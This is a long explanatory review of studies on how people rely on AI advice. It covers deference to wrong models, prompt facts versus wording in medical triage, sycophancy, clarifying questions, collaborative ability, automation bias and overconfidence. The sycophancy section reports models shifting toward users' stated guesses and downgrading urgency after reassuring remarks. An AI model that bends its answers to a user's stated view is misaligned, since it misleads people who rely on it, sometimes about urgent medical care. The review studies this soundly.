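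The other three experiments also tested the effect of payment. Paid participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries do in search engines.

| Experiment | Payment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
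| Advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Advice on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the model gave fewer right answers than people without it, so some must have abandoned answers they knew or could have guessed. People with access were also much more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants' confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100 with the model and 29.6 without it.

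Payment made people somewhat more careful. They consulted the model less often, and those with access to it got more answers right, but they still declined to answer much less often than people without it. Based on the percentages in the experiment with payment reminders, people with the model would lose about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without it. Answering "I don't know" to all six would have lost them nothing.

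Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the model was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. A model is usually a good source on films, and someone who expects it to be right 80% of the time should expect to make money by following it, even with a penalty for errors. The experiment shows that people rarely protected themselves against a model that failed without warning, but it doesn't show that they had lost the ability to judge when they knew enough to answer.

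### When following the model is sensible

Outside the laboratory, models are right much more often. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the study's film questions correctly, although all the models tested failed on the hardest one. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that following AI advice is usually rational, and that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as sharply when the model is usually right. If they did, that would mostly be an improvement, because people would be giving right answers instead of saying "I don't know".

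Shaw and Nave also write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Their data support this more strongly than their emphasis on harm suggests. Their chatbot was wrong on about half of the puzzles, yet people usually did better with it than without. The figures in the last column combine results from puzzles where the chatbot's advice was right and puzzles where it was wrong. The figure for the first experiment is the average of the two published results.

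| Experiment | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 51.3% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Second, 30-second limit | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

A chatbot that was right half the time helped people who were right less than half the time on their own. It didn't help the group that received payment and feedback, who were right more than half the time without it.

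An invented example shows how nearly always deferring to the model can help or hurt. Suppose someone can answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without help, and their errors are unrelated to the model's. When only the model is right, they switch to its answer 90% of the time (a RAIR of 90%). When only they are right, they keep their own answer 20% of the time (an RSR of 20%).

| | Model right 95% of the time | Model right 50% of the time |
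|---|---|---|
| Both right | 570 | 300 |
| Only the model right | 380, of which the person switches in 342 | 200, of which the person switches in 180 |
| Only the person right | 30, of which the person keeps 6 | 300, of which the person keeps 60 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 200 |
| Right in the end | 918 | 540 |

Deferring to the better model gains this person 318 right answers, while deferring to the worse one loses them 60. They would break even with a model that is right about 57% of the time, slightly below their own 60%. Someone who could answer 800 of the questions correctly alone would get 939 right with the better model and 570 with the worse one. To gain from deferring this much, they would need a model that was right at least 78% of the time.

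Current models are usually on the favourable side of that line. Even on the hard questions of AA-Omniscience, the answers four leading models gave were right 79% to 96% of the time. But in the 2024 test of legal research, the answers from GPT-4 and from Westlaw's tool were right only a little more than half the time. Newer models probably do better on law, but in the same week a user can still ask about some subjects where a model's answers are usually right and others where they are often wrong.

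Not knowing which subjects the model is unreliable in may lose people few right answers on average. If 90% of the first person's questions were on subjects where the model is right 95% of the time, and the rest on subjects where it is right half the time, deferring to the model on every question would give them about 880 right answers out of 1,000. Relying on their own judgement in the weak subjects would raise that to about 886.

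## How much does the user's prompting change the answer?

Most of the accuracy figures in the earlier sections come from questions that researchers wrote out in full. Real users leave out details, and the answer may depend on one of them. The facts in a *prompt*, the text a user gives a model, generally matter much more than its style. In one careful test, polite phrasing made no measurable difference on average, and adding "think step by step" now helps little because models already do this without being asked.

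A user asking the ibuprofen question from the first section can change the prompt in several ways. They can add facts ("I also take a diuretic"), state the purpose ("I need something for back pain for two weeks"), ask an open question ("Which painkillers are safe for me?") or a leading one ("Ibuprofen is fine, isn't it?"), or change only the wording ("Please think carefully"). These changes have very different effects, and researchers have measured some much better than others.

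### From a full description to a final answer

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost when ordinary people have to describe the problem. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, including gallstones, pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering in each.

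The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient. Participants chose a level of care on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the web. A control group used what they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

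The table shows how often at least one condition from the doctors' list appeared at each step.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's side of a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition 29 percentage points less often in conversations with users than when it was given the full scenario. Users' final answers included one less often still, by at least 31 more points. Better prompting mainly addresses the first drop, because the second happened after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition.

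Participants had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants named 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they chose only slightly better than chance. Naming fewer conditions also made a match less likely, which explains part of the second loss.

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming at least one relevant condition. The groups did not differ measurably in choosing the right level of care. Participants chose correctly 43.0% of the time overall, while GPT-4o alone was right 64.7% of the time.

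Bean and colleagues collected these data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now out of date. There appears to be no comparable trial yet of the public using a model released in 2026. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that alone would not have improved the results much. GPT-4o already named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had all the facts, so most of the possible improvement is in the conversation between user and model.

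Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and it did well on different scenarios than they did.

### What people left out

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out some of the information needed. One participant given the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of the 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

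More detail didn't always help. In two conversations, the model started with correct suggestions but added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia".

Two participants given the brain haemorrhage scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency. But only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, the classic sign of this kind of bleed, so the different advice may reflect the missing detail as much as inconsistency in the model. The advice to lie down was dangerous even without that detail, because the symptoms in the first message can also mean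 meningitis.

Several participants mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" The natural reply is a paragraph about stress, whereas "What could be causing this?" allows for causes the user hasn't thought of. Bean and colleagues didn't measure how much closed questions reduced accuracy, so the case for open questions rests on a few transcripts and common sense.

### Advice before questions

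When a patient's complaint is vague, a doctor asks questions about it. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested whether recent models do the same. They use the term *preformulation gap* for the difference between a patient's vague first message and a usable description of the problem. Most medical benchmarks skip this gap because they start with a description that a clinician has already organized.

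In July 2026, the researchers gave four scripted cases to three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. One patient begins with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and mentions a "sugar problem" and a skipped shot only later. Those details mean the vomiting could be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of having too little insulin.

In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. Several of these replies also asked questions, but a patient who has just read about bland food and small sips of water may well stop reading. The models were more careful when the patient's first message sounded alarming. All three replied to "chest hurt" with emergency warning signs and questions.

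Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction for the model to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency, correct any unsafe plan, recommend a suitable level of care and write a summary for a clinician. With the instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before asking questions.

The instruction also changed how OpenAI's model answered an ambiguous message from a 60-year-old man with stomach pain, who wrote that he was going to "drink and sleep". Without the instruction, the model answered as if he meant water and encouraged small sips, but with it, the model advised against alcohol.

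Telling the models to ask questions first didn't ensure that they asked the right ones. In a second set of runs, another model played the patient and gave clinical facts only when asked, until a scripted line revealed the danger. Diabetes came up before that line in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. In a case about a possible blood clot in the leg, the long car ride that raised the risk came up in all six runs. A user who types "ask me questions first" should still list their illnesses and medicines.

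Once the skipped insulin was mentioned, every model recognised the danger and recommended more urgent care. This fits Bean and colleagues' trial, in which the models did well if they had the facts. But the newer study is a small demonstration, with four cases, each run once. It also relied partly on a simulated patient, and simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in the earlier trial.

### Facts, style and answer format

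In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, on *triage*, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. They reported that its advice was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Their prompts resembled an exam in that the model had to choose one of four lettered options, ranging from staying at home to going to the emergency department, and could not ask questions.

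Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much triage results depend on the format of the evaluation. In their first study, five models answered questions about 17 new scenarios. The models chose an appropriate level of urgency 63.6% of the time with exam-style prompts and 70.1% of the time with messages like those a patient might write. This suggested that models give better advice in natural conversation.

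The result reversed in the second study. The researchers rewrote 60 cases from the original study as patients' messages, without adding or removing facts. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did slightly worse with these messages (78.7%) than with the exam-style prompts (81.8%).

The first study had changed several things at once, including the facts in some of the messages. The second varied the style of the message and the format of the answer separately:

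| | Model answers with a letter | Model answers in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style case | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's message | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Everyday language did not lower the model's score when it had to answer with a letter. The score dropped only when the model answered in prose instead, and part of that drop came from the scoring, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had to translate each prose answer into a letter.

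The scoring mattered most in the four cases that the original study counted as clear emergencies. Of the prose answers to patients' messages, 50% were scored as not urgent enough, compared with 21% of single-letter answers. But all the low-scoring prose answers recommended same-day care, often with a condition such as going to the emergency department if blood sugar was high. The scale had no letter for same-day care, so the scoring models chose "within 24–48 hours".

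Requiring a one-letter answer can also change the advice itself. On an asthma case in the first study, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it could answer in prose and in none of 25 when it had to pick a letter. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 25 runs with prose and 4 with a letter. Both Claude models recommended it every time in either format. A user who asks for "just yes or no" may therefore miss the condition the advice depends on.

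The facts in a prompt made a larger difference than its style. Half of the 60 cases included measurements such as vital signs or laboratory results, and the other half gave only symptoms and history. When models answered patients' messages in prose, they were right 84.7% of the time with measurements and 72.6% without. This 12-point gap is about four times the difference between the exam-style prompts and the patients' messages. But it probably overstates the value of the facts, because Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the same answer key after removing the measurements. Without a blood sugar reading, for example, a less urgent recommendation might sometimes be reasonable.

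Stating what the answer is for may help too. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the model to triage like a frontline clinician and to consider how serious a condition might be separately from how soon the patient must be seen. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% with this instruction, compared with 74.2% to 86.7% in the four formats above. The researchers ran this test only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A user could make the same distinction by asking "Do I need to see someone today?" instead of "What is this?"

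### Do wording tricks still work?

Advice on prompting often recommends particular phrases. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The researchers asked each question 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question".

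The wording sometimes made a large difference on individual questions. GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 points higher with one phrase than with the other on one question, and 63 points lower on another. Over all 198 questions, it did about equally well with both. A user can't know in advance which phrase will suit their question, so neither is worth adopting as a rule. An answer that changes when the user rewords the question is worth checking.

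A line in the prompt specifying how to format the answer made the models more consistent. Without it, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points. The share it answered correctly in most attempts did not change measurably.

The best-known prompting technique is *chain-of-thought prompting*, asking a model to reason in writing before it answers, for example with "Let's think step by step". Its measured benefit has become small in some tests, and Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. They ran Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models they tested, on competition mathematics with its built-in reasoning mode off. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy by only 2.7 points over asking for only the final answer.

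The model had written long answers to 79% of the questions despite the instruction to show no working. The researchers then forced direct answers by writing the opening words for the model and stopping it a few words later. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 16.0 points higher than these forced answers. Written reasoning is still valuable, but the user no longer has to ask for it. The current flagship models of three leading developers reason by default, and users can't turn the reasoning off.

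Users can more easily do harm by suppressing the model's reasoning. Another common technique is to show a model a few solved examples before the real question. Ariel and colleagues gave 29 smaller models five solved school mathematics problems that showed only the final answers. The examples lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points compared with an ordinary request for the final answer. The models had apparently copied the short format, since the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. When the researchers compared forced answers with and without the examples, the examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points. Examples that leave out the working can therefore help with the task and still lower overall accuracy.

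The benefit of such techniques hasn't shrunk equally for every family of models. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three families. Structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and sometimes made it perform worse, but Qwen2.5 still gained substantially from solved examples. These models are all old now, so the comparison is better evidence of a trend in one family than of what works today.

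Researchers also disagree about how sensitive newer models are to wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and concluded that much of the reported sensitivity came from rigid scoring, which marked a correct answer wrong if it used a synonym. When a language model judged the answers instead, accuracy varied much less between prompts. But *Brittlebench* (2026) found that every model it tested was still sensitive to changes in the prompt, most of all in its surface form. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that later models need fewer carefully made examples but can still react to phrasing, the order of turns and the requested format.

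The triage results suggest that both sides are partly right. Scoring accounted for some of the difference between formats, but Gemini's 25 changed recommendations on the asthma case differed in meaning, not just wording.

### Questions that suggest their own answer

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view, whether or not that view is correct. It lowers the model's accuracy when the user is wrong and makes the model's agreement weaker evidence that the user is right.

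Suppose someone asks 100 yes-or-no questions and would guess 60 of them correctly. When the questions are worded neutrally, the model is right 90% of the time, whether or not the person's guess is right. Now suppose the person states their guess in every question, and this makes the model switch to that guess on a third of the questions where it would otherwise have disagreed.

| | Neutral questions | Leading questions |
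|---|---|---|
| Model right | 90 | 80 |
| Model agrees with the person | 58, of which 54 right | 72, of which 56 right |
| Model disagrees with the person | 42, of which 36 right | 28, of which 24 right |

In this invented example, a model's answer that matches the user's guess has a 93% chance of being right if the user asked neutrally and kept the guess private, but only 78% if the user stated it. When the model disagrees with the guess, it has an 86% chance of being right in both cases, but it disagrees less often when the guess is stated. How often real models change their answers to match a stated guess varies with the model and the subject.

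Evidence from 2026 shows that a reassuring remark can change medical advice. Hua and colleagues cite a study of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which some messages mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, these remarks multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by 11.7, and most changes were towards less urgent care. If 5% of recommendations would have changed without the remark, about 38% would change with it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6.

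Models differ in how much the prompt changes their answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models 16 versions each of an asthma case and a ketoacidosis case from that study. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether the message contained an anchor, a remark that could pull the answer in one direction. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in seven of the 16 asthma versions and nine of the 16 ketoacidosis versions, and was especially inconsistent when the anchor was present.

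These tests come close to measuring sycophancy, but a relative's opinion isn't quite the same as the user's own. A model might also have good reason to consider a relative's remark, since someone who has seen the patient may know something that isn't in the message. That reason is weaker for "It's nothing serious, is it?", which adds no information.

The remedy is for users to give the model all the facts but hold back their own opinions until it has answered. One participant in Bean and colleagues' trial apparently withheld information on purpose and used it later to test the model's suggestions, but leaving out a symptom makes a wrong answer more likely. Holding back only a favoured diagnosis does no harm, and it makes any agreement with the model more meaningful.

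### When the model asks the questions

If users don't know which facts matter, a model could interview them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested this on people with real symptoms. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, also an older model. In one version, the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four kept asking for information, using either standard questions from medical training or questions the model chose.

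The researchers compared the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses with the diagnosis participants said a clinician had given them. The clinician's diagnosis was on the list 77.5% of the time when the chatbot asked standard questions and 72.1% when it chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, accuracy was 27.57% higher in the four versions where the chatbot interviewed the user than in the one the user led. This implies that the user-led version was right about 47% of the time if the 27.57% is in percentage points, or about 59% if it is a relative increase.

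All four interviewing versions did significantly better than the user-led one, which is the best evidence that a model can make up for a weak prompt. But this result covers only the chatbot's list of diagnoses. Breda and colleagues did not measure what participants concluded from the list, the step where at least half of GPT-4o's loss occurred in Bean and colleagues' trial. Only 1,228 of the participants reported a diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong.

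Questions from the assistant can also make people less careful with its answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone then saw one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each failed to meet one requirement. For example, someone who needed a lock installed within a week might be recommended one that would take two weeks to arrive.

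| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Answers with an error accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions accepted more of the assistant's answers, both correct and faulty, and the gap in acceptance between the two hardly changed (22 points without questions, 24 with them). They also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although their general trust in the assistant was not measurably higher.

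Participants were most likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of answers with an error there, compared with 43% of answers with an error elsewhere. The late delivery was easier to overlook if the assistant had asked whether someone would fit the lock themselves and then recommended one that suited that choice. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether the exchange itself or the more personal answer it produced caused this.

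The researchers wrote the errors into the answers in advance, so the model's questions could not prevent them. In real use, the questions should improve the answers, and the benefit depends on how much. At the acceptance rates in the table, if 20 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, people would accept about eight of the wrong ones. When the model asks questions first, people scrutinize its answers less. The questions must therefore prevent at least a quarter of the errors, leaving no more than 15, to keep people from accepting more than eight.

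In Breda and colleagues' study, the interviews reduced the share of wrong lists by about 40% to 50%, well over a quarter. If people become about as careless after a medical interview as they did after two questions about a smart lock, they would still accept fewer wrong answers than if the model had asked nothing. But symptoms and smart locks are very different subjects, and nobody has measured both effects in the same experiment.

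## Is skill with a model different from knowing the subject?

People who solve problems well alone tend to do well with a model too, but the correlation is too weak to predict who will do best. This seems to be partly because some people are better than others at working out what to tell the model. Knowing the subject helps most when the model is wrong. People are poor judges of how well they do with a model, and AI literacy questionnaires are little help in assessing it.

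### Two abilities for each person

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) estimated each person's *individual ability* to work alone separately from their *collaborative ability* to work with a model. They used an existing dataset of 11,008 answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered at least three questions alone, then answered others with a chatbot running either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, assigned at random. They earned ten cents for each right answer.

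People working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone. Access to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and access to Llama raised it by about 16, even though Llama alone was less accurate than people alone.

Raw scores are a poor measure of one person's ability, because someone who happens to get three easy questions will look better than someone who gets three hard ones. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used an *item response model*, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions together:

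chance of being right alone = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

chance of being right with the model = 1 / (1 + e^−(κ − β − γ))

Here θ is a person's individual ability and κ is their collaborative ability. β is the question's difficulty for someone working alone, and γ is how much working with the model changes that difficulty. The chance of a right answer is 50% if ability equals difficulty, 73% if ability is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher.

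Suppose Carla has an individual ability of 1 and a collaborative ability of 1.5, while Dev has 0 and 2. A question has a difficulty of 1 for someone working alone and 0.5 for someone using the model. Alone, Carla has a 50% chance of getting it right and Dev has a 27% chance. With the model, Carla's chance is 73% and Dev's is 82%.

If such reversals never happened, a single ability for each person would predict their answers just as well. It predicted them clearly worse.

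### How different the two abilities are

Individual and collaborative ability correlated at 0.34, so individual ability accounts for only about 12% of the variation in collaborative ability. But most people answered just three questions alone, too few to measure their individual ability well. Among those who answered six, the correlation was 0.64 and the share was 41%.

Estimates of individual ability from these people's first and second sets of solo questions correlated at only 0.82. A correlation of 0.64 is fairly high by comparison, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap. Assuming two abilities still predicted this group's answers better than assuming one, so the abilities probably do differ, but by less than the 0.34 suggests.

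The models helped weaker solvers most. An extra unit of individual ability would raise a 50% chance of being right to 73% for someone working alone, but only to about 61% for someone with a model. Riedl and Weidmann write that working with AI narrows the gap between the best and worst users by 59%, but that figure is the fall in variance, which is measured in squared units. The standard deviation, a more natural measure of the gap, fell by about 35%, partly because strong solvers had limited room to improve.

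### Working out what to tell the model

Riedl and Weidmann attribute collaborative ability partly to *theory of mind*, the capacity to reason about what someone else knows, believes and wants. A user who applies this capacity to a model notices what information the model lacks, supplies it, and allows for the model's weaknesses.

To measure this, they had GPT-4.1 read what each person wrote to the chatbot on each question and score it from 0 to 5. People scored higher if they described their own level ("I'm a beginner in physics"), corrected a misunderstanding or asked whether the model could be wrong. They scored lower if they wrote "answer this question" without including the question, or asked for something trivial, such as the number of years in a decade. Saying hello or thank you also raised the score, though it seems a poor sign of insight into what a model knows. However, a stricter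 version that left out these courtesies predicted success with the model better.

People with higher scores did better with a model but not measurably better alone. The scores correlated only weakly (0.22) with the part of collaborative ability that individual ability doesn't predict, and they account for roughly 5% of the differences between people in that part.

GPT-4.1 also rated how helpful the chatbot's replies were. It gave higher ratings when the person generally showed more theory of mind, and on questions where a person showed more than they usually did. Individual ability made no measurable difference to these ratings. But GPT-4.1 scored both sides of the conversations, so a bias toward a certain style of exchange could explain some of the link between theory of mind and helpfulness.

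In the same analysis, the further people's messages departed from the original wording of the question, the worse the replies were. Each question contained all the facts, so people could do well by pasting it in. The patients in Bean and colleagues' trial had no text to paste and often left out symptoms. In real life, people need some knowledge of the subject to see which facts matter, so individual and collaborative ability may be more closely linked than they were when people could paste in the question.

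Collaborative ability also includes deciding whose answer to use. About half of the participants answered each question once before they could consult the chatbot. In the 1,395 cases where only the person or only the model was right, RAIR and RSR added up to 147%. Someone who switched answers regardless of who was right would score a total of 100%, which is about what Schemmer and colleagues found with hotel reviews. The 147% is approximate because Riedl and Weidmann counted the model as right if it usually answered that question correctly by itself, regardless of what it told the participant.

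People gained even on questions that the model usually got wrong by itself, unlike in an older experiment with one-way advice that Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed. The model could still have supplied some of the right answers, since a model that usually gets a question wrong might get it right 40% of the time. But the people who gained most on these questions were largely the same ones who gained most on the others, so collaborative ability isn't just a willingness to copy.

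The study didn't randomly assign some participants to be taught to think about what the model knew, so it can't show that doing so improves results. Participants who did this may simply have been more careful people, who write better prompts and check more. Each person also used only one model, so it's unclear whether someone good with GPT-4o would be equally good with another. Both models are now old, and the questions were all multiple-choice. A newer model that asks for missing facts might make this skill less valuable, while one that works alone for hours might make it more valuable.

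### Rejecting wrong answers

Someone who knows the subject can use that knowledge, as well as the model's manner, to recognise an error. The best-known evidence for this comes from radiology and predates the use of LLMs there. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

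| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but more than doubled accuracy when it was wrong. Even so, very experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the two columns cover different images, and part of the drop in accuracy may have come from harder images.

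Sánchez points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. Expertise would add less with a more accurate system. At the rates in the table, very experienced readers would beat inexperienced ones by about 10 percentage points overall if 30% of suggestions were wrong, but by only about 4 points if 5% were.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings of the same brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3% without AI. Moderately experienced readers dropped from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each group contributed only 30 readings of these scans, so the results only roughly indicate the size of the effect.

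Professional training protects less against what an AI leaves out than against what it marks wrongly, because a wrong mark gives an expert something to disagree with. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

Riedl and Weidmann's data give less support to the idea that ability protects people. They estimate that someone who would have been right alone has a 14% to 16% chance of ending up wrong with GPT-4o, and that this risk is nearly the same for the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of participants. These estimates are simulated from the fitted equations because many participants never answered the same question both alone and with the model. The participants also probably differed less in ability than a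 new radiologist and a very experienced one. The radiology studies are therefore better evidence on what deep knowledge of a subject adds, although they test advice about images, not conversation with an LLM.

### Finishing the work and understanding it

An expert can reject a model's mistakes on a long task only by looking at the work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company spend 30 minutes on a data-science task with an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight counted as experts and 12 as novices, based on their own ratings of their experience.

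The participants had to build a program that predicts which employees will leave a company, but the data didn't record who had left. The agent tended to obscure this problem. It might label everyone who worked long hours as likely to leave, then predict that label from their working hours. A program like this reports an accuracy above 90% but has learned nothing about who leaves. Of the 20 submitted notebooks, 11 contained this error, which data scientists call label leakage.

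| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of their own solution | 51% | 22% |
| Validity of the solution | 59% | 50% |
| Ran the whole analysis and showed example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |

Experts understood more of what they had made than novices did. Two experts and no novices noticed that their program was circular. But fewer experts finished, because they more often broke the task into parts and questioned the agent's choices, which used up the half hour. With more time, they might have finished as often as the novices. The difference in validity is too small to mean much with so few people.

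Expertise didn't help people who never looked at the model's work. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. One of them gave the whole job to several agents, didn't read their intermediate work, and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Two novice designers produced notebooks with every required part but also scored zero on understanding.

People who trusted the agent more before the session were much more confident in their results afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better. Experts tended to trust the agent more than novices did. Only one expert counted as sceptical, so the study offers almost no evidence about experts who distrust AI.

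### Can people judge their own skill?

People who could tell when they were doing badly with a model might slow down or ask for help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell how well they are doing in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*. They had 246 people solve 20 law school admission problems and consult GPT-4o at least once on each. On average, participants got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. Their average confidence was 82% when they were right and 77% when they were wrong. Discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was only 62%.

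A second experiment offered a bonus for accurate self-assessment and included a group without AI:

| | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate of own score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

GPT-4o raised people's scores and their estimates by about the same amount, so they overestimated themselves about as much without it as with it. The title of Aalto University's own account, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, attributes this error to AI, though people also made it without AI. Overestimation is still a practical problem, because someone who thinks they got 17 answers right probably won't look for seven mistakes.

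Overconfidence can also make people rely on AI too little. In *Knowing About Knowing*, people who overestimated their own performance relied on AI advice less than those who judged themselves accurately, and did worse. Too much confidence in an answer produced with a model, by contrast, leads people to skip checking it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests this can happen because people find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one.

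People don't accurately predict how much they will use a model. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people said they would use AI for 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. For the easy versions, which included adding 27 and 56, they predicted 20% and the actual rate was 38%. Ma and colleagues found that people's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how much they delegated.

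### What AI literacy questionnaires measure

*AI literacy* usually means understanding what AI systems are and being able to use them and judge their output. In their first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues measured it with SNAIL, a questionnaire in which people rate themselves on 31 statements. The questionnaire gives separate scores for technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application.

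The paper's abstract links higher AI literacy to less accurate self-assessment, but only one of the three SNAIL literacy scores, technical understanding, showed a measurable link. It correlated at 0.21 with how much people overestimated their results, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The correlations for critical appraisal (0.10) and practical application (0.05) could easily be chance. None of the three scores had a measurable link to how many problems people solved, or to how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

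Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's account that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. Someone can know how a neural network learns without knowing which symptoms to mention when asking a model a medical question.

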